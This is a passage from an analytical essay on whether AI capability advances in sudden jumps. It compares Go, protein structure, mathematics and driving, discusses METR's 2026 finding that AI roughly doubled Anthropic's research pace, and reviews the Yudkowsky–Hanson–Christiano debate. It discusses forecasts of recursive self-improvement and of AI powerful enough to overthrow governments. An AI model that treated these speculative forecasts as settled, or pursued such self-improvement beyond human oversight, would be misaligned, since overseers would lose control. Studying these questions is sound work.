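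Christiano now expects powerful AI much sooner than he used to. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Smooth but very steep progress could also produce such AI in a year, so he hasn't necessarily changed his mind about jumps.

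Most jumps improve AI only in the field where they happen. AlphaGo Zero's training loop made it better at Go and at nothing else. AI research is an exception because its product is AI. If a system suddenly became much better at finding ways to train models, companies could use its discoveries to build better models for law, medicine, and AI research itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the end point recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point.

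A narrow jump in AI research would become a broad one only if the discoveries were useful across many subjects. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that they usually are. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also proved good at continuing text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models for school mathematics and simple programming, but these models are a weaker example because their clearest gains have been in subjects with checkable answers. Even a training method that works in any subject may need a reliable grader in each one.

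### Five parts of the work

Some tasks in AI research are almost as easy to score as Go, and others are harder to score than driving. The times in this table are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Part of the work | How exact the score is | What one check costs | Whether small-scale results predict large-scale ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code | Exact, if the output stays the same | Seconds to hours, often on one machine | Mostly, though new delays can appear when thousands of chips work together |
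| Lowering training loss | Exact | Hours on a small model, weeks on a large one | Often, but some improvements shrink or vanish |
| Small experiments on a model's abilities | Exact on a given test, loose as a measure of usefulness | Hours to days on a few chips | Less reliably, because some abilities appear only in stronger models |
| Full-scale training runs | Exact on tests, loose as a measure of usefulness | Weeks or months on thousands of chips | Does not apply, since this is the large scale |
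| Choosing research directions | No agreed score | Months or years | Rarely, because a good direction may pay off only after much more work |

Speeding up code is the part of AI research most like Go, because a program can time the new version, compare its output with the old one's and move on to the next attempt. Choosing a research direction is the least like Go, and models have done badly at it. When Epoch AI tried out models on its own work, they fell short at designing informative experiments.

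Lowering the training loss is the most important case, because the score is exact and the gains can be general. In reply to Patel's forecasts on X, Cindy Wu objected that most of the work of building general AI is turning fuzzy goals into measures that a system can't game. Patel answered that loss on text the model has not seen is already such a measure for pre-training. For other kinds of progress, he suggested testing how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematics problems it can solve.

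That only partly answers the objection. Loss is hard to game on text that is new to the model, but a model with a lower loss is not always more useful. Each of the other tests measures one kind of ability, and a system could become excellent at video games without getting better at deciding which experiment to run.

Wu also asked where the training data would come from. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public text collections and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text. Machine learning researchers can do both without being experts in the subjects the text covers. Patel and Han spent between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 on computing, so some useful research questions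 are cheap to test. But the study used public collections, and companies may get more of their recent gains from private data or from tasks that human experts write for them.

AI research has neither of the other two properties. It is one of the best-funded fields in the world, and the most informative benchmark results are often private, because companies test models internally for months before releasing them.

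### How many ideas a computing budget can test

A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Suppose a company tests ideas on a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens of text, and its full-scale model has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 2 trillion tokens.

small test: 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 operations

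full-scale test: 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 operations

One full-scale test would therefore use as much computing as 10,000 small ones. If the company has 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 operations a second, either would take three and a half days.

The small tests use far less compute than full-scale ones, but their results can be misleading. Suppose 1 idea in 100 helps at full scale, and a small test passes 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. Of the 10,000 ideas, 90 good ones and 495 bad ones pass, so only 15% of the apparent successes are real. Testing all 585 at full scale would take 585 times the original budget. Retesting them on medium-sized models, each with 10 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens, would still take almost six times the original budget.

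An AI system would help this company a lot if it produced better ideas, but little if it only produced more, because the company already has more than it can test. If 2 ideas in 100 were good instead of 1, the same small tests would turn up 180 good ones, and 27% of the apparent successes would be real. Good judgment about what to test can substitute for computing power, though it is harder to train a system to have good judgment than to work fast.

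In Go, the test was the same as the real task. AlphaGo Zero's trial matches were full games on a full-size board, so DeepMind didn't have to guess whether a good result on a small board would hold on a large one.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators were at the company from August 12 to October 29 and did roughly the work of 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or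 unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column of this table applies the jump formula to the year after October 2025.

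| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate | Years ahead of the old trend after one year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it | about 1 (0.3 to 2) |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | 0.4 |

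METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make later progress look faster, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Even the highest figure puts Anthropic only two years ahead of trend, compared with roughly ten for DeepMind in Go. Anthropic's gain also built up over a series of models, so it looks more like faster progress than a sudden jump. Outsiders could easily have mistaken it for a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The scores no longer fit that pattern once the internal models are included.

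METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make major contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

The size of the effect surprised some close observers of the subject. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected a 2026 speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

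Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR cautions that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

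Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research much faster but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version called it plausible that the pace had more than doubled, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a pace 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

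Anthropic said in a securities filing in the first week of November that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Later that week, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company seemed to have crossed it already. The published estimate is 1.9, but its margin of error extends well to both sides of 2, so it can't establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

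### Is computing or researchers' effort the bottleneck?

Developing new ideas in AI takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If computing power is the bottleneck, an AI system that works a hundred times faster than a person will spend most of its time waiting for chips to run its experiments.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimated how much AI must be speeding up researchers if overall progress has doubled. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better algorithms. Suppose each normally supplies half of it. If computing keeps growing at its usual pace, algorithms have to supply three times as much as before to double the total:

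0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2

If algorithms normally supply two-thirds, they have to supply two and a half times as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

The next step is from discoveries to labour. In Cotra's model,

rate of discovery = labour^*a* × experiment computing^(1−*a*)

When *a* is one half, labour and computing matter equally, and making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that after several months of fast progress this speedup would take about ten times as much labour, as if each researcher did ten days' work every day.

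The answer depends heavily on *a*. This table shows the labour needed to make discoveries 2.5 times as fast with the same amount of computing, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

| Value of *a* | Labour needed |
|---|---|
| 3/4 (labour matters more) | 3.4 times |
| 1/2 | 6.3 times |
| 1/4 (computing matters more) | 39 times |

A 39-fold increase in useful labour seems hard to believe at a company where AI can't yet do the most important work alone. If METR is right about the size and cause of the acceleration, computing power is probably not yet a severe bottleneck. AI may also have made experiments more efficient, for example by catching bugs before a run starts, which would have the same effect as more computing power.

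Cotra notes that the estimate of ten is close to the informal estimate of about twelve from Anthropic's staff. That agreement is weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and previous research had found that people are bad at answering such questions.

Code output is easier to count, and Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Thomas Kwa of METR analyzed what this could mean for research, though some colleagues disagree with his analysis. If researchers originally spent half their time on work other than coding, and every project needed both kinds of work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the amount of useful code. So an eightfold rise means that the proportions have changed or that some of the code is worth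 little. In one version of Kwa's calculation, coding became at least 23 times as fast, but researchers became only 2.75 times as productive because the rest of their work limited the gain.

Computing and labour are also becoming harder to separate, since AI labour runs on chips. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) cites OpenAI's figures for the 10% of its researchers who use AI most. Their daily use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 each at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. At $7,000 a day, that is $1.75 million per researcher over 250 working days. A company short of chips would have to weigh that use against running more experiments.

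### Patel's forecast and Erdil's

Until the autumn of 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Mathematics was a large part of the reason. Models have solved famous problems but, as Toby Ord has argued, there is very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, not only to prove conjectures. AI companies mainly want models that train more efficiently or perform better, and they don't mind much if nobody knows why a trick works. A system that keeps combining known ideas and testing them could therefore be more useful to an AI company than to a mathematics department.

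Patel's example is the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks they could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already seen how useful attention, its central technique, could be. This suggests that good combinations of known ideas can go unused for years. But the right combination is easy to identify in hindsight. In 2015 a researcher would have had to find it among many others that looked just as promising, and testing each one would have required training runs. Mathematics is a poor guide here, because a proof checker can settle in minutes whether a long proof is valid, whereas a small training run gives only a hint of what will happen at full scale.

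Patel also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This shows how quickly Anthropic has handed work to Claude, but it doesn't show whether the last and hardest part of the work will go as quickly.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a slower path. In a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, published on November 27 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" within three years. In that scenario, AI systems keep finding better ways to use a fixed pool of computing and real-world data, and each improvement speeds up the next for long enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation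 is 2040, sooner than the three more decades Erdil predicted in a previous interview with Patel.

Erdil's main reason is that there is too little evidence that the feedback would continue for so long. Progress would keep speeding up if, for example, each round needed twice as much research as the one before, because the easy ideas had gone, but also made AI good enough to triple the rate of research. If the first round took 12 months, the second would take 8, the third about 5 and the fourth less than 4.

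If computing stays fixed and each round triples only the labour, then with *a* at one half the rate of research rises by the square root of three, about 1.7 times, which is less than the doubling needed. The second round takes almost 14 months and the third 16. AI still helps researchers a great deal in this version, but progress slows.

METR's estimate of a doubling fits either version, since it covers only about the first year of the process. It is therefore much stronger evidence for Patel's claim that AI is already speeding up research than for the claim that the speed-up will feed on itself. METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which counts somewhat against Erdil. But Anthropic redacted that analysis, and a year is short compared with the run of improvements that a software-only singularity would need.

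## Which properties go with sudden jumps across the cases

The table compares the cases. The last column gives the largest jump the evidence supports, in years of earlier progress. A question mark means people could reasonably disagree about the entry.

| Case | Precise objective | Easy practice or checking | Fixed public benchmark | Small field | Largest jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | About 10 years |
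| Protein structure | Yes, but narrow | Yes, through an archive | Public, but not fixed | ? | 2 to 8 years |
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 2 to 4 years |
| Image recognition | Yes | Yes, through labelled photographs | Yes | ? | 3 to 6 years? |
| Driving | No | Partly | No | No | 2 to 3 years? |
| Mathematics | Yes, for proofs | Yes | Partly | No | Centuries on some records, little or nothing on test scores |
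| General language models | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | About 1.5 years? |
| AI research | Partly | Partly | Mostly private | No | About 1 year, built up gradually |

Go is the only case that clearly had a small field, so any link in this table between small fields and large jumps depends heavily on that one case. Protein structure would strengthen the link if a few hundred specialists count as a small field. It is also unclear whether image recognition had a small field, because many people worked on it but few used the kind of network that won in 2012.

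### Comparing cases that differ in few respects

DeepMind's results in Go and chess come close to a controlled experiment, because the company used nearly the same training method for both games and both have exact rules. It published the Go version in October 2017 and the chess version in December. AlphaGo Zero ended up about 3,250 Elo points above Crazy Stone, the best of the older Go programs, while AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish in chess was 50 to 100 points. Most of the difference between these leads must therefore come from how strong the existing programs already were.

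Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year and chess programs only 57, so converting these leads into years reduces the contrast between the games rather than creating it. At the chess rate, AlphaGo Zero's lead would equal 57 years of progress. The comparison doesn't show why chess programs were so strong, since decades of work and the success of ordinary search in chess could each explain it.

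Mathematics resembles Go in its objective and in how results are checked, but it had far more money behind it and still produced sudden results, so at least some kinds of jump don't require a small field. In Go, the strength of the programs jumped, whereas in mathematics the list of solved problems jumped while the models' test scores rose quickly but fairly steadily.

Driving differs from Go in all four properties, so we can't tell from its lack of a large jump which of them matters. Comparing driving with mathematics is more useful. Companies spent enormous sums on both, but only mathematics had an exact objective and a quick way to check answers, and only it had sudden results. Money alone does not seem to make up for slow or vague feedback, although self-driving companies also had to deal with vehicles, regulators and the risk of killing people.

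People had prepared the answers in advance for both image recognition and protein structure prediction, but progress was more sudden in proteins. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi argues that the "ImageNet moment" for proteins came in 2016, when a paper by Jinbo Xu's group first showed that deep learning could make a real difference to structure prediction, and not with AlphaFold 2, as some commentators had said. He thought AlphaFold 2 was more like reaching the ImageNet accuracy of 2020 in 2012. Image recognition made those eight years of progress in many published steps, whereas one company made most of the equivalent progress in proteins in two. Neural networks arrived in both fields, so their arrival alone can't explain the difference.

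### How a neglected field can jump

How exact the objective is and how easily results can be checked determine how quickly a system can turn computing power into skill. A small field leaves a gap between what people have achieved and what is already possible. A public benchmark lets everyone see the change.

A simple model shows how they fit together. Suppose that the best result anyone could get with existing ideas and computers rises by 100 points a year. A handful of researchers can't try everything, so the actual record rises by only 50. After ten years the record stands at 500, although 1,000 is possible. Then a large company enters the field and within a year reaches the best possible result, which by then is 1,100 points.

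gain: 1,100 − 500 = 600 points

600 ÷ 50 = 12 years of progress; 12 − 1 year elapsed = a jump of 11 years

Now suppose the field was crowded and the record had been rising by 95 points a year. After ten years it stands at 950. The same company gains only 150 points, which is a jump of about seven months. In general,

jump = *T* × (*p* ÷ *a* − 1)

where *T* is the number of years from the start until the gap closes, *p* is the yearly rise in what is possible and *a* is the yearly rise in the actual record. The jump grows with *T*, which fits Brundage's point about long-neglected problems.

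Fast feedback matters because the company has to learn quickly to close the gap in a year. If each attempt took months to judge, closing the gap might take ten years. The record would then climb from 500 to 2,000 at 150 points a year, which is three times the old rate but not a sudden jump.

The model also implies that a jump should often come with a lasting speed-up. Once the gap has closed, the record can rise only as fast as the limit of what is possible, but here that is 100 points a year, twice the old rate. Grace found that 15 of 38 historical technology trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Reasoning models fit the pattern on a smaller scale, since Epoch AI found both a one-off gain and a trend two to three times as fast.

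Protein structure is a harder test of the model. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi warned in 2018 that the benefit of DeepMind's excellent engineering might not recur, because "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once". The model implies the same, since a gap that has closed can't close again. Yet DeepMind made its larger jump two years later, at its second contest. The first AlphaFold may have closed only part of the gap. It is at least as likely that the second AlphaFold's new design raised the limit of what was possible, which the model assumes rises steadily.

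That limit had also been rising before DeepMind arrived. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, by couteiral, a researcher who joined the field in 2017, traces the 2020 result to a decade of slow work on a single idea. After the 2022 contest, The Decoder's *CASP15 AlphaFold's success brings new challenges* quoted AlQuraishi saying that "the low-hanging fruit has been picked". His remark fits either explanation, since we would expect it in any field that has used up its easy gains.

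### A benchmark can also hide a jump

Greenblatt argues in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that public benchmarks can make progress look smoother than it is. His example is batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals inside a neural network in a steady range during training. Image-recognition networks came to depend heavily on it, but the paper that introduced it lowered the best ImageNet error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%.

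Greenblatt suspects that the researchers stopped improving their system once they had the record. If many teams do this, a large advance is published as a series of small ones, and the public doesn't see for a while how much more the method can do. DeepMind had different incentives in Go. It kept improving its program long after it had beaten every rival program, and the public saw the full size of its lead.

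A commenter on Greenblatt's argument replied that this adds points to the curve but doesn't prevent a real jump. That seems right. The effect depends on how many teams compete for the record and how hard it is to beat by a wide margin. Greenblatt concedes that researchers behave differently when a large improvement is easy, and thinks ResNet, a later network design, was such a case. So when many teams compete, smooth scores are weaker evidence of smooth underlying progress than they appear.

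### Ten large jumps in the history of technology

The wider history of technology is a better test of the small-field idea than eight cases from AI research. AI Impacts examined 38 trends, including the sizes of ships, the spans of bridges and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. Jumps of that size made up an average of 14% of the total progress in a trend, although the average trend had only about one per thousand years. AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so technology in general probably has fewer. Its sample included chess and ImageNet but not Go or protein structure.

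Several of the ten events fit the idea that neglect leaves room for a jump. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel made the *Great Eastern* about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, apparently because he thought it was a good idea, and it ran at a loss for years. In the First World War, Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high. Grace suggests such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building, because it was only accurate enough to hit a target the size of a city.

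The second telegraph cable across the Atlantic is an even clearer example. The first cable failed in 1858, after about a month, and eight years passed before another worked. Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support. People knew a cable could work, but hardly anyone would pay for it. One businessman, Cyrus Field, seems to have led all five attempts and kept raising the money.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, doesn't fit. Many teams were competing for a large cash prize offered by a newspaper. The winners crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liners, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of 351 years. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the Atlantic speed record until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping, so years of gradual improvement showed up in the record all at once.

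The sudden run of solved problems in mathematics probably came from crossing a similar threshold, the level of good human mathematicians. Neither this jump nor the one in aeroplanes required earlier neglect of the field.

Room for improvement can also build up when people are wrong about what is possible. This happened with superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance. Physicists discovered them in 1911 and gradually found ones that worked at higher temperatures. By the 1980s they understood the standard theory to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C), which kept them away from the right materials. In 1986 two researchers tried an unexpected class of ceramics, and a year later a related material worked at over 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

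Protein researchers had made a milder mistake of this kind. According to AlQuraishi, they were so used to feeding predicted contacts into a complicated folding program that few could see the program was unnecessary. DeepMind's team also tried conventional folding methods, and discovered only halfway through the 2018 contest that a much simpler procedure worked just as well.

Room for a jump therefore seems to matter more than the size of the field. Neglect can create that room, but so can a threshold or a shared false assumption, even in a crowded field. Thresholds and false assumptions are harder to spot in advance than neglect, because it is easier to count researchers than to identify the good ideas they have wrongly dismissed.

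### Features jump more often than overall performance

AI Impacts also sorted its trends by what they measured. A feature is something good about a product that isn't its main purpose, such as a ship's size. A performance measure is closer to that purpose, such as how much cotton one worker can clean in a day.

| What the trend measured | Trends | Jumps of 10 years or more, per trend | Jumps of 100 years or more, per trend |
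|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

These counts are less reliable than the list of ten events because they include jumps from noisy or sparse trends, but the difference between features and performance is still large. This difference indirectly supports the small-field idea, because manufacturers usually try harder to make a product useful than to make it enormous.

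There are at least two other explanations. Overall performance depends on many parts, so a leap in one may barely change the total. Yudkowsky used this argument in the 2021 discussion with Christiano and Cotra to explain why world economic output grows smoothly. Grace adds that product features may be easier to measure, which would make their jumps easier to find. The study leaves open whether trends become smoother when people put more effort into them.

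The group's researchers guessed, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much effort people had been putting into improving some of the measures. The guesses cover only 15 of the 88 jumps, all of them in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and average about 2.7 for both the larger and the smaller jumps. Trends without a jump have no ratings, so we can't tell from these numbers whether effort makes a jump less likely. The ratings also depend a lot on the measure. The steamship *Oregon*'s 1884 speed record gets a 4 for effort as passenger transport and a 1 as a way of delivering weapons.

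Mathematics fits the pattern in the table quite well, since individual records jumped while broad test scores did not. Go is an exception. The whole purpose of a Go program is to win, and Elo measures how often it wins, so the jump in Elo was a jump in performance itself.

### Few cases, famous cases and private work

Four yes-or-no properties can combine in 16 ways, and the AI cases cover only a few of them. No case combines an open-ended task with a small field. Driving, general language models and AI research all lack an agreed overall objective, but they have also attracted enormous investment, so either fact could explain why they had no large jump. The properties also tend to occur together. An exact score makes it easy to set up a public contest, for example, and work with many practical uses attracts money but is often hard to score.

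Measuring jumps in years also makes fast-moving fields look smoother. The length of task that AI agents can handle has been doubling about every 131 days, so a ten-year jump would take nearly 28 doublings at once, making the tasks about 250 million times as long. Even a one-year jump would make them seven times as long, which would surprise almost everyone. The small numbers for language models partly reflect how quickly they were already improving.

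The choice of cases is a more serious problem. People talk about Go and protein structure because they jumped. Suppose companies invested heavily in 50 small fields with exact objectives, and only two jumped. Both would become famous, and anyone who studied famous jumps would find the same properties in each, even though only 4% of the fields with those properties had jumped. RNA structure is a real example of a field that had an exact score and a public contest but did not jump, and few people outside biology hear about such failures.

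AI Impacts' history has a similar weakness. Grace notes that two kinds of trend might jump equally often, but if outsiders are better at guessing which trends of one kind contain jumps, that kind would look more prone to jumps in the sample. Critics can also dispute the choice of measure. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant objected to people who "deliberately pick the time window and the metric" to suit a narrative. That participant was defending the view that nuclear weapons were a real break with the past, but someone who wants to find a jump could pick the window and metric in the same way. For example, Claude's result on the zeta function represents centuries of progress by one measure of mathematics and almost none by another.

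Private development can make a faster trend look like a jump. Suppose a public record has been rising by 10 points a year. A company matches it, then privately improves its program by 3 points a month for two years. When the company publishes, outsiders see a gain of 72 points. That is 7.2 years of progress at the old rate in two years, a jump of 5.2 years. The company's staff saw the same gain arrive monthly, in steps each worth less than four months of progress at that rate.

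The timing of a discovery can affect how large a jump looks in contest results. DeepMind found AlphaFold's simpler folding procedure in the middle of the 2018 contest. If the team had found it a few months later, the improvement might not have appeared in the results until 2020, in which case the first jump would have looked smaller and the second larger.

AI companies now test their models privately for months before release, which should make jumps in general language models look larger than they are. Secrecy therefore probably doesn't explain the small jumps in the table. But it can still delay when the public learns that progress has sped up, as it did at Anthropic, whose public models alone did not clearly show the change.

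## Whether the argument against a broad jump succeeds

People who call Go and protein structure special cases are making roughly this argument:

1. The jumps in Go and protein structure prediction depended on special properties: a precise objective, easy practice or checking, a fixed public benchmark and a small field.
2. General capability mostly lacks those properties.
3. A jump in one area is evidence about another only to the extent that both share whatever caused it.
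4. So the jumps in Go and protein structure give little reason to expect a broad jump.

The conclusion is about how much a precedent is worth. It doesn't say that a broad jump won't happen, and nothing in the steps would support that. Bayes' rule shows the difference:

odds afterward = odds before × (chance of a jump in Go if a broad jump is coming ÷ chance of a jump in Go if it isn't)

Suppose that in 2015 someone gave a broad jump a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If they think a jump in Go is twice as likely if general AI will also jump as if it won't, AlphaGo should raise their odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. If Go's special properties would have produced a jump either way, AlphaGo is not evidence about general AI, and the chance stays at 20%. The argument can lower this person's estimate from 33% to 20%, but lowering it to 2% would take separate evidence that general AI improves smoothly.

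The cases support step 2 better than step 1. AI improved suddenly at mathematics despite enormous investment, and the most important feature of Go seems to have been a gap between what programs could do and what was already possible. If such a gap causes jumps, the argument succeeds only if general capability doesn't have one. That is much harder to show than the lack of an agreed score, because nobody can measure how much better current methods could be.

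### What Yudkowsky took from AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay continued his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", their word for a very fast rise from weak AI to AI far beyond human ability. Hanson expected AI to depend on knowledge and special-purpose components that many companies would build up and sell to one another. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design, or "architecture", could matter more.

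Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. People had spent centuries working out and teaching openings and tactics for Go, and DeepMind's program got better by ignoring them. One laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple design, without relying on a market of suppliers. This progress also happened without AI improving itself, the mechanism Yudkowsky had mainly relied on in the debate. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

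He also granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI. He argued that if even general AI had to advance slowly, one subject at a time and with help from a whole industry, then narrow AI, which lacks whatever makes people so adaptable, should not have advanced as suddenly as AlphaGo did.

In 2021 he added that a forerunner with 95% of a technology's ideas need not have even 10% of its impact. For example, no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His favourite example was human evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten, the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step made little difference to the world, but the second led to mathematics and spaceships.

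The later step took about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. If AI research, which began in the mid-1950s, kept the same proportions, the equivalent would be

71 years × 7 ÷ 500 ≈ 1 year

Astral Codex Ten calls this comparison forced, and it is, since evolution and AI research have no reason to keep the same pace.

Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Once it has one, sales rise sharply, but only because nobody had tried to sell anything before. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so they should already have found any small change that makes a system far more useful.

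Yudkowsky replied that evolution never selected humans for building nuclear plants either, but the abilities it selected for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another also worked for physics. He and Christiano also disagree about the biology. Christiano thinks the main difference between chimpanzees and humans is brain size, whereas Yudkowsky points out that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours.

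The comparison shows that a fairly small change in design can bring a very broad gain in ability. It is much weaker evidence of how likely that is when thousands of people are looking for such changes. Christiano's answer is incomplete because AI companies don't train directly for usefulness. They train models to predict text and pass automatic checks, so models could gain some abilities that nobody was aiming for. But companies also watch how customers use their models and can change course within months, which evolution could not do.

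### Hanson and Christiano on why progress should be gradual

Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, powerful tool. Computers have long been superhuman at sorting lists and fitting a line through data, and neither ability brought general AI much closer. Programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. One more tool was therefore little evidence that a few simple tools would ever be enough. After DeepMind's earlier success in Go, Hanson had written on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a single innovation can sometimes transform one product, but that "big lumps are rare". In his view, most of the value comes from many small improvements, and most innovation from detailed practice.

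One reader who leaned toward Hanson's view said that it would count against that view if AI systems kept getting more capable without getting more complicated, and something close to that has happened. Kokotajlo later commented that much of Yudkowsky's essay could apply to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple, standard design and a lot of computing to beat many specialised programs without any extra training for the task. Hanson had also estimated from past rates of progress that human-level AI might take centuries, which now looks far too long.

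However, a simple design doesn't necessarily lead to sudden progress. Language models suggest that Yudkowsky has so far been right, and Hanson wrong, about whether general ability can come without a huge collection of specialised parts. But these models have improved fairly steadily, as the gradualists expected, and their largest recorded jump was equal to about a year and a half of progress.

Also, Hanson was asking whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world, which is a narrower question than whether there will be a broad jump. Several companies could make a broad jump in the same month, as two of them did with the proof of VP ≠ VNP, without any of them getting far ahead of the others.

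Christiano's case rests on two generalisations: making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and the more valuable it would be, the more people are already working on it. So by the time a technology matters to the world, a large industry has usually done most of the work of developing it. Inventions can appear suddenly, but they have little effect at first. After the Wright brothers' first flight, aeroplanes had to become much better before they were important, and by then many people were building them.

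On this basis, Christiano forecast that world output, which now takes about 25 years to double, will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He was not very confident, and gave about a 30% chance that the one-year doubling would come without a four-year doubling before it, and 10–20% to the more extreme future that Yudkowsky imagines. Another participant pointed out that one set of estimates of world output contains two similar accelerations, around the time people took up farming. Christiano conceded that he had been wrong to think such an acceleration would be unprecedented, though he doubted the estimates.

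He also said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if investment leapt from $100 billion of research in total to $1 trillion in a single year. Four companies planned to spend roughly $650 billion in 2026, which is not far below $1 trillion, but their spending had built up over several years, and much of it pays for serving customers.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the historical part of this case more precise. If about one technology in 20 has had a sudden, large effect on the world, Shah would start with a 5% chance that AI will do the same and change that estimate only for a specific reason. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought this was like walking into a bookshop and worrying that it won't have the book you want because most shops don't sell books. Bensinger argued that we already know general intelligence once changed the world, so the record of ships and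 steam engines hardly matters.

Shah answered that the human brain did not seem to be different in kind from a neural network. If it isn't, general AI should arrive through more of the same progress, and the ordinary historical rate is a sensible starting estimate. The breadth of today's language models makes Shah's view more plausible than it was in 2021.

### Where does a field end?

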